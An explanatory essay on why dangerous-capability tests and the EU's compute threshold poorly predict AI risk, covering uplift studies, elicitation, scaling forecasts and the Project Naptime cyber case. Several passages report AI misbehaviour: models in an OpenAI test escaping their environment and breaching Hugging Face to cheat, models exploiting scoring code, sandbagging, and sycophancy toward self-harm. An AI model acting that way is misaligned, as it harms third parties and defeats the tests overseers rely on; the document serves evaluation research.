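# Why current tests cannot reliably show whether an AI system is dangerous, and what research would help

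## What it would take to show that an AI system is dangerous

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a person through making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models run these tests before release, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. The results matter because several companies have written capability thresholds into their safety policies. These are levels of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. If a model crosses one, its developer may have to delay its release until the safeguards are ready.

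People can agree on an AI system's test scores and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), by Luca Righetti, who studies AI risk, describes a typical dispute. Some people had argued that models with scores in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad contestants could soon teach terrorists to make a deadly flu. Others replied that such scores measured recall of things anyone could look up. The two sides disagreed about what the scores implied about danger, and inferring danger from a score takes more assumptions than either side usually states.

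### Danger depends on the setting

A system's capability is what it can do given the right prompts, equipment and motivation. Its propensity is what it tends to do when free to choose. A locksmith can open most front doors but almost never burgles a house. Judging the risk to a particular house would require knowing both facts, and whether the house has an alarm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a demonstration that an AI system can complete a task is weak evidence about when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the way people have deployed it would allow it to cause harm.

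*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, illustrates the remaining factors by comparing a harmful outcome to a gate of some height. Each actor has a ladder that already has some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials and a laboratory, and a model adds more. A model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so a novice stays far below the top of the gate, while a state with a nuclear industry may get noticeably closer. The key measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the other means available.

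CSIS reports two results that show how much the choice of task matters. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of the danger. Together they support the narrower conclusion that models helped with the written part of the job and gave no measurable help with the laboratory work, though a trial of that size could have missed a modest effect.

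Sometimes no human attacker is involved. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. The outcome depended on the models' skill, their tendency to cheat, and the existence of a route out. It also depended on the defenders at Hugging Face, who used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

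### From a threat model to expected harm

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually test whether a system is dangerous, a process that can fail at every stage. They start from a threat model, an account of who could cause which harm with the system and by what steps. They then design proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable substitutes for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer takes some precaution. If it can't, the developer infers that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability and releases it.

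The threat model has to cover every route to harm that a person or an AI system might take. This may be feasible for misuse by people if the testers know the subject as well as the attackers do, which is difficult when the attacker is a state. It is harder for systems that act on their own, because they may find a route that no human considered.

The proxy task has to be necessary for the dangerous one, so that a model that cannot do the proxy cannot do the dangerous task either. If there is another way to do the dangerous task, failing the proxy does not show that the model is incapable of it. This is a concern about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Open Philanthropy, a funder that called for better tests in early 2025, asked that high scores go with high real-world performance and low scores with low. This is hard to check when nobody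 may ethically run the real task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are to each other, and trusting a proxy for less similar ones only once it predicts performance on similar tasks well. The suggested threshold is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results that were not used to fit the prediction. This would weed out useless proxies, but it could still leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is weak support for a decision about bioweapons.

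A test score can also be too high or too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) documents models finding the answers to a benchmark, exploiting the scoring code or taking some other shortcut that satisfies the grader. Scores can be too low when elicitation is inadequate. Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training, and testing that brings out less than the model can do is called under-elicitation. A frequent cause is poor scaffolding, where scaffolding is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a procedure for working. The model may also refuse the task, although a determined attacker may be able to get round the refusal. A harder problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

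For these reasons, a score applies only to the configuration of the model that was tested. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators record how they accessed the system, which settings and tools they used, and what budget they had. Tests can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

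The last step, estimating expected harm from capability, has the weakest evidence. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, suggests combining measured uplift with the number of people who might try to cause harm, how likely they are to try, and their chance of success in real conditions. In the simplest form, the extra harm is the number of potential attackers multiplied by the chance that each one tries, the increase in the chance of success due to the model, and the damage from a success. A capability test informs only the estimate of the increase in the chance of success. The Forum concedes that there is no agreed method for estimating the other three factors.

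The factors do not necessarily change together. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, notes that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the actual harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that tests with representative numbers of human participants remain uncommon, so even the uplift term is often a guess.

### Before training, before release, after release

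Developers who assess a model before training it cannot test it directly. One rough guide is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. According to the Forum, some companies exempt planned models below a set FLOP level from detailed assessments, unless a model has a worrying speciality such as biological sequence data. The alternative is to test today's model for a precursor capability, a weaker ability that should appear before the dangerous one and give warning of it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the precursor must in fact appear first, and that the gap must be wide enough for testers to notice the precursor before further training produces the dangerous capability. Nobody has a method for establishing either condition in advance.

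Developers can test a trained model before release, but they have little time. The Forum estimates that automated comparisons with older models take a few days and that closer study of specific skills takes up to a couple of weeks, or longer if something odd turns up. Developers may also test a late snapshot while the final model is still changing, but the Forum does not regard the techniques for applying those results to the final model as reliable.

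After release, the system being judged changes again as users build scaffolding, connect tools and train the model further. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (Righetti, 2024) cites Anthropic as a developer that tried to allow for this. Claude 3 triggered none of Anthropic's hard tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the company gave a 30% chance that it might trigger at least one within three months. A company can respond to such a finding if it runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot recall the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once it has published them. The Forum therefore suggests giving test results an expiry date.

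### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A genuine success in even one set-up establishes a lower bound on a model's capability, and no later test can overturn it. An upper bound, a level the model cannot exceed, is much harder to establish because every set-up would have to fail, and testers try only a handful. Some critics deny that testing can establish an upper bound at all.

In practice, the claim is usually more modest. For misuse, testers need to cover only what an attacker could realistically do, and they can give themselves advantages the attacker lacks, such as a version of the model without refusals or permission to train it further. Barnett and Thiergart accept that if testers fail even with these advantages, that may justify some confidence. They see no equivalent for harm that a model might cause on its own, because testers would need to get close to the true limit of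 its abilities, which the model might try to hide.

A gap in testing is not evidence that a system has a dangerous capability the tests missed. It can still be a reason for caution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that uncertainty about a system can weaken control over it even if its capabilities have not grown, because a safeguard may depend on a mistaken picture of what the system does.

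### Righetti's view: failing reassures, passing proves little

Righetti sees the asymmetry the other way round. He argues that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but that nobody yet knows whether a model that passes is dangerous. In his example from biology, the UK institute had experts write questions that a web search would not answer, and models did as well as PhD students who spent an hour on each. Those questions tested only knowledge. Future House, a start-up that applies AI to science, tested whether models could find the fault in a failed laboratory protocol, and in 2024 they did far worse than PhD-level researchers. Even if the models had passed, a sceptic could have objected that a layperson wouldn't know what to ask, or how to handle a pipette.

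The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the claims differ. A pass does show that the model can do the proxy task, but Righetti argues that doing the proxy task is still far from causing the harm. He is confident in what a failure shows only if the test is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. He set out these conditions when he examined OpenAI's case for releasing its o1-preview model in 2024. OpenAI had concluded that o1-preview could not meaningfully help a novice make a CBRN weapon, and it cited three multiple-choice tests as stand-ins for laboratory help.

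| Test | Clearly easier than coaching a novice? | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: repairing faulty lab protocols | Yes | 81% | about 79%, with web search |
| Gryphon: unwritten know-how about pathogens | Plausibly | 69% (near-final version) | OpenAI gave no figure |
| Cloning Scenarios: planning multi-step DNA work | No | 39% (near-final version) | about 60%, with special software |

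The model matched the experts on the easiest test. It fell clearly short only on Cloning Scenarios, which is arguably harder than what a terrorist would need. So no test met both conditions, and Righetti could not tell whether the model had crossed OpenAI's threshold. He doubted that OpenAI could either. In a comment on the piece, the researcher who created BioLP-bench, another protocol test, raised a further concern. GPT-4o and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53% and 48% on ProtocolQA, but 17% and 7% on BioLP-bench. The two tests supposedly measure the same skill, but they showed rather different gaps between the models.

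Righetti's rule therefore works best when the concern is a novice who needs the model's help at every step, and when the model still does badly on an easy test after testers have tried hard to elicit its abilities. It works poorly when the model may be sandbagging or may reach the goal in a way a human wouldn't. It also applies less and less often, because it offers reassurance only when a model fails easy tests, and models are passing more of them. CSIS cites a 2025 finding by the UK institute that frontier models had passed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests.

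A model's success on a test is stronger evidence of danger when the test is closer to the real harm. In computer security the test can be almost the same as the harm. If a model breaks into a real company's network, a sceptic can hardly dispute that it is able to. For biology, Righetti proposes working backwards from a "gold standard" test. Researchers would recruit a large group of non-experts, give each $50,000 and a secure lab fitted out like one in a garage, and see who could make a relatively harmless virus in three months. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. He admits that hard choices remain, such as whether a 5% success rate would be enough to justify drastic action. A reader also pointed out that if both groups mostly succeeded, the result would be frightening but the model would not be the cause.

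Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that Righetti assumes policymakers must show that a model is dangerous. They contrast him with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a treaty to cap AI development and want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". If a test is inconclusive, the release goes ahead under Righetti's assumption but not under Miotti and Wasil's. The UK institute has stated that evaluations cannot at present certify a system as safe, so a strict version of the Miotti and Wasil rule would probably stop most frontier models today, which its supporters may intend.

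### What companies do

Industry practice follows Righetti's logic fairly closely. Developers use cheap tests to rule danger out, and expensive ones for the models that the cheap tests don't clear. According to the Forum, a developer can begin with a relative assessment, which compares the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model consistently scores lower, the developer can stop there. This works for models well behind the frontier, but it is not much use for the most capable model in the world, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

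A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill that experts think stands between an attacker and the harm, often by comparing the model with human experts. This again assumes that the skill is necessary. The experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, or an attacker may combine two models that each fail alone. Threat simulation drops that assumption and has people, or the model itself, attempt a safe version of a long stretch of the attack. The Forum considers this the most direct evidence widely available, but warns that it can also understate or overstate the danger. A small sample can hide a real effect, while an organised study with a ready laboratory removes obstacles that a real attacker would face. Threat simulations are also so expensive that companies may not be able to repeat them for every model. The Forum gives no detailed guidance on when a result should trigger stronger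 safeguards.

### What the official reviews conclude

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be in real-world use. The report attributes this gap to benchmarks that do not measure what they are meant to, systems that behave differently outside the test, and failures that no one thought to test for. In one study it cites, researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

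According to Bengio and colleagues, benchmarks often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness, but tests could also miss dangerous capabilities because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The Forum had earlier judged that sandbagging without prompting did not yet appear to be a significant risk. Bengio and colleagues also report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Righetti had feared that decision-makers would dismiss such evidence as too flimsy to act on, but these companies did act, by adding safeguards rather than halting release.

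In May 2026 Singapore convened more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries to agree on priorities for safety research. In findings published that July, they concluded that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. They also concluded that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and that established methods cannot estimate worst-case risk with high confidence. They cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, which in April 2025 reportedly missed a degree of flattery that led the model to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

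The Singapore group's research priorities address specific weak steps in the inference from a test score to a conclusion about danger. To make scores more informative, the group asks for more reliable elicitation, ways to infer capabilities that are rare or suppressed, and tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. To connect scores to harm, it asks for better threat models, more uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. It considers that progress on dangerous-capability tests could be critical within several months. In its call, Open Philanthropy also asks about the period after release, which the Singapore list covers only lightly. It wants to know which improvements in tools and training should require a developer to test a model again, and how anyone would know that those improvements had arrived.

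Outsiders also need to be able to check the answers. The Singapore group favours secure facilities where evaluators never get direct access to the model's parameters and the developer never learns exactly which tests they ran. The group considers such facilities technically possible already. The main things still missing are the engineering and a decision about how much access each kind of test requires.

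## Judging a model before it is trained: the European Union's compute threshold

A model's capabilities cannot be tested before it is trained, so the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses training compute, which a developer can work out in advance. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which means a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could damage public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether the presumption is sound depends mostly on how well compute predicts a model's capabilities.

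### What crossing the line triggers

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that companies should estimate a model's training compute before the main pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, because they allocate their computing budgets well ahead. The Commission can therefore receive the notice before the model is trained. A model above the threshold is still legal, but its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks throughout its life, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

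These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

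Developers can estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For large language models, they can instead use the approximation C ≈ 6PD, where C is compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens comes to 1.08 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a developer could in good faith estimate 9 × 10^24 for a run that really took 1.1 × 10^25.

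A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold can argue, when it gives notice, that the model is an exception. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission's view is that a model with safeguards still poses a risk that someone has to manage. It can submit evidence that the model will not match the most advanced ones, including "forecasted benchmark results (for example based on scaling analyses)". *Article 52* also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

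The EU has not revised the number, although the Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve, and for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capability and risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to address implementation problems such as missing standards, but the consolidated text of 27 July still has 10^25, and the figure appears unchanged in early December. The Commission had also not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing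 *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

### Why regulators count arithmetic

Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, gives three reasons for using training compute as a threshold. Developers know it before training, capability tends to rise with it, and outsiders can check it because very large runs need chips, electricity and money that leave records. Capability tests can't be run before the model is trained. Heim treats the threshold as a first filter that picks out the models that deserve a closer look and exempts thousands of small developers from scrutiny.

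The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, though the most suitable one at present. A filter only has to be right often enough to justify using it. But a developer can also use a forecast to argue that the presumption should not apply to its model, and then the forecast has to be right about that one.

### From loss to skills

The best evidence for forecasting concerns a quantity called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

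L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

With these values, a model trained at the EU threshold on twenty tokens per parameter has a predicted loss of about 1.85. Ten times as much compute, at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, lowers the predicted loss to about 1.80. Both predictions may well be accurate, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether the larger model can find a flaw in a web browser or repair a failed laboratory protocol. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small change in it can hide a large change in one rare skill.

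OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are the classic case. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes accurately predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also predicted what share of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It grouped the problems by how hard smaller models had found them and left out the 15 hardest. The forecasts were mostly close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The report says that other abilities remained hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew at the time, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Leaving out the hardest problems was sensible if the aim was a good fit, but safety forecasts are mostly about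 problems that small models can't solve at all.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists skills that large models have and small ones lack. On a set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. If dangerous skills behave like this, a test that finds none in today's model is weak evidence that the next model will lack them.

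Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently, will score 11%. At 90% it will score 35%, and at 99% it will score 90%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. They found that over 92% of the reported jumps on one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

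This argument is a good reply to the claim that jumps are mysterious, but it is less reassuring about safety than it seems. Real attacks are often all-or-nothing too, since one fatal mistake in a virus recovery protocol means that it yields no virus. Small errors in forecasting the steady quantity also compound over many steps. If a task has twenty steps and a forecaster predicts 95% reliability on each when the truth is 97%, the predicted chance of finishing is 36% and the real chance is 54%. This calculation is simplified, because in practice the steps are not independent and a model may correct its own mistakes.

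Researchers have since measured how well skill forecasts do:

- Bhagia and colleagues, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), used small models costing 1% of the target's compute to predict the scores of two larger models. They were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests and about 7 points out, on average, on four others.
- Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), re-examined published data and found that performance followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely.
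- Pimpale and colleagues, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), predicted scores for the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. They expected 87% for the best agents and 54% for agents with little elicitation.

The date of the last forecast has now passed. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was a little too high. The forecast for the second category was more than 15 points too low. Models in a deliberately minimal scaffold, which roughly match that category, were already scoring above 70% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they did not account for extra computing at the time of use.

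Errors of this size are large if a company's legal duties depend on the forecast, though they would be tolerable if a regulator only wanted a rough idea of how good next year's programming agents will be. All three studies forecast performance on ordinary benchmarks. A forecast about biological weapons would have the same errors, plus uncertainty about whether the proxy task represents the real one.

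### The same ability for less compute

A fixed compute threshold also becomes a weaker guide to a model's capabilities each year, because developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

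A model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train would be at four times the EU threshold. At the central estimate, the compute needed to match it halves every eight months, so two years later a developer could do so with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. The later model would need only 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the halving time were five months, but 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the threshold, if it were fourteen. The range within this single study is therefore too wide to tell whether a two-year-old threshold still covers the models it was written for.

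Something close to this happened with V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the 6PD rule, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold and less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4. One exam is weak evidence that the models are equally capable, but it would be odd to presume systemic risk from GPT-4 and not from V3.

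The law defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not take this to mean a fixed level. By December 2024 GPT-4 was no longer among the best models, so a model that only equalled it might rightly fall outside the definition. But a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen does not become safer when another company trains a better one. The relative definition is a reason to raise the compute threshold as the best models improve, while concern about a fixed level of danger is a reason to lower it as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that level. Much of the argument over updating the threshold depends on whether it is meant to track the best models or a fixed level of danger.

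Newer ways of using compute weaken the proxy further. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. DeepSeek used this method to build R1 from the V3 base model, and reported using about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what V3 had taken. V3 scored 39% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and R1 scored 80%. The Commission's rules do count this stage, including the compute a model uses to generate its own practice data, but counting it makes little difference when 5% more chip time doubles a score. The loss formula does not help either, because reinforcement learning does not aim at predicting text.

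The threshold does not count compute spent when a model is used. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it reported a score of 74% on the AIME mathematics exam from a single attempt at each problem and 93% when the system chose among 1,000 attempts. The training compute was the same in both cases. A user with a large budget can therefore get a more capable system than the one classified under the threshold. Better scaffolding or further training can have the same effect.

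Some developers might exploit these gaps deliberately. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four ways to do this: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a trained model into a bigger one, and relying on inference, which is the computing done when a model runs. The Commission's guidelines, published five months later, narrow some of these loopholes by counting the compute used to produce any weights that a developer builds on. They do not close the distillation loophole, in which a developer trains a large model and then trains a small one to imitate it. The developer need not count the large model's training compute in the small model's total.

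### Watching for warning signs

Companies' plans rely less on compute alone. They test the current model for precursor capabilities, and if they find none, they assume that a somewhat larger model will be safe too. The margin between the last clean test and the point where danger might begin is called a safety buffer. Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), the company would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and set its warning signs so that a model without them was at least a sixfold increase away from danger.

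*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways this can fail. One is testing too rarely. If the true gap between precursor and danger is a threefold increase in compute rather than a sixfold one, a company that tests at every fourfold increase can find the dangerous capability already present at the first test after the precursor appears. More frequent testing would fix this if somebody knew how small the gap might be, but it would take more resources.

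The other failure is that no precursor appears, or that it appears at the same time as the dangerous skill. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a common cause, such as a new elicitation method, could improve the weak skill and the dangerous one on the same day. Testing every week would not help. They consider the whole approach unjustified at present. That seems a fair criticism of relying on the buffer but a less persuasive reason not to look for precursors, because one that does appear is still useful information.

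A missed warning matters more for some threats than for others. If the threat is misuse by outsiders, the company can still test the finished model and decide not to release it, as long as nobody steals it first. But testing after training may be too late if the model might act on its own, because people inside the company are already using it. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

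### Compute limits as the lesser evil

Many people who defend compute limits accept most of these criticisms but argue that the alternatives are worse. If tests can't establish an upper bound and precursors may not appear, a rule that applies only once a danger has been demonstrated will sometimes take effect after the harm. Governments can at least observe and restrict compute beforehand. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) takes this argument furthest. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt frontier development everywhere. Controls on specialised chips are central to the plan because frontier training currently needs many thousands of these chips, though Barnett and Scher acknowledge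 that this could change.

Critics object that such limits catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, faults the EU for using "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" in a law it had first built around how people use a system. An inefficient model that nobody would choose for an attack can exceed 10^25 FLOP, while the rules may not cover a specialised model, however much compute it used. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model normally has to generate language, or images or video from text. This excludes models of weather or physical systems, and probably models that produce only genetic sequences. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fifth of the threshold. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but the compute threshold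 did not require them to.

How much these mistakes matter depends on what the limit does. Under the EU's rule, the developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some testing and paperwork, and the Commission can extend the same duties to a dangerous general-purpose model below it. Under a hard cap, the harmless model would never be built and its benefits would be lost, while the dangerous one could still be built even though the cap's supporters believed they had prevented it. Compute is a rough proxy for danger that can justify the EU's duties, but a permanent cap would need much better evidence about where danger begins, or else a belief, like MIRI's, that the danger is great enough to justify stopping many harmless models.

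The threshold could be improved by updating it on a schedule. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study prepared for the Commission's research centre, sets out a way to do this and recommends regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and outside experts. Regulators could also measure capability directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining scores from several benchmarks into one measure of general capability, weighted according to patterns in existing models' results. This would catch capable models trained with too little compute to reach the threshold, but only after training, unless someone can forecast their scores. The benchmarks it gives as examples, such as GPQA-diamond and HumanEval, are also now saturated, so the measure would need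 new tests about as often as the compute threshold needs updating.

### Forecasting research that would help

Developers already train series of small models before a large run and use them to make private forecasts. They could register those forecasts before the large run, for specific proxy tasks in biology or hacking, and later publish the errors. The Commission could ask for the same from any developer that contests the presumption. A few dozen scored forecasts would show how quickly errors grow between a tenfold and a thousandfold extrapolation, and whether forecasts tend to underestimate what the large model can do. The forecasts should include tasks that every small model fails, which OpenAI left out.

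To assess safety buffers, researchers could take pairs of skills in which one is a supposed precursor of the other. They could then check, across many families of models, which skill appeared first and by what factor of effective compute. Much of this work would take few resources, because the weights of many older models are public. If the order often reverses, companies should stop treating a missing precursor as reassurance. If the precursor reliably comes first, the smallest gaps in compute between the two skills would suggest how often to test.

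Regulators also need to know how much pre-training a given amount of reinforcement learning or inference is worth on a given task. Barnett and Scher include related questions in their agenda of roughly 400. They ask how the compute needed for frontier systems is changing, what the growth of inference implies, which compute governments would have to monitor after a halt, and how governments could verify that known data centres were complying. The answers depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 300 in forty months, for a training run of the same length, and inspectors who visited only the largest data centres would miss it.

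## A failed test that later passed: GPT-4 Turbo and software vulnerabilities

In April 2024 a team at Meta published a set of security tests for language models, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on one part of it. Two months later researchers at Google reported scores of 0.71 and 1.00 for the same model on the same part. They also reran Meta's original version and got 0.02, so the improvement came from the software around the model, not a better model. Barnett and Thiergart use the case as their main example of under-elicitation.

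### What the two teams did

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested models on small flawed programs, generated at random so that no model could have memorised the problems. One common flaw is the buffer overflow, in which a program copies input into a fixed block of memory without checking its length, and a long input overwrites the memory next to the block. The model had to find an input that would overrun the block and set a neighbouring number to a particular value. It earned half marks for the overrun and full marks for the right value. Most models scored zero, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense".

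The test gave the model the program and required a single answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in software, thought this was unrealistically hard because human researchers work by trial and error. Their scaffolding, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. The model had up to 16 steps per attempt and could start afresh up to 20 times. The scaffolding automatically checked whether each attempt had worked.

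| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer-overflow tests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, rerun by Project Zero | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Project Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Barnett and Thiergart describe the original result as GPT-4 Turbo exploiting 5% of the flaws, which is not quite right because the 0.05 is an average that includes half marks. When Project Zero reran Meta's prompt, every success earned only half marks, so the model did not fully exploit a single flaw even in 20 attempts. The 0.71 may also include some half marks, but a score of 1.00 requires full marks on every problem, so with Naptime the model fully solved them all within ten attempts.

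The results were less dramatic on a second group of tests, in which the model had to crash a more complicated program. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 over 20 attempts, but Naptime was only part of the reason. A more reliable crash detector had already doubled the single-attempt score to 0.32 with the old prompt. Some of the programs also had an unintended shortcut to a crash. Once Project Zero removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 on a single attempt with the old prompt and 0.32 with Naptime. Over ten attempts, it scored 0.32 with the old prompt and 0.51 with Naptime. The set-up had therefore lowered the original score, while the shortcut had raised it.

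Weaker models gained less from Naptime. Over 20 attempts on the buffer-overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with the old prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 until Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. Its score then rose to 0.72. They expected the same sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo, so 0.21 may not be that model's real limit.

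Neither team thought GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Glazunov and Brand wrote that such tools would have to improve substantially before they mattered to security researchers' daily work, partly because a real system may have no flaw to find. Meta's conclusion about real attacks may well have been correct in 2024, even though a score of 0.05 was poor evidence for it.

### How much each kind of help adds

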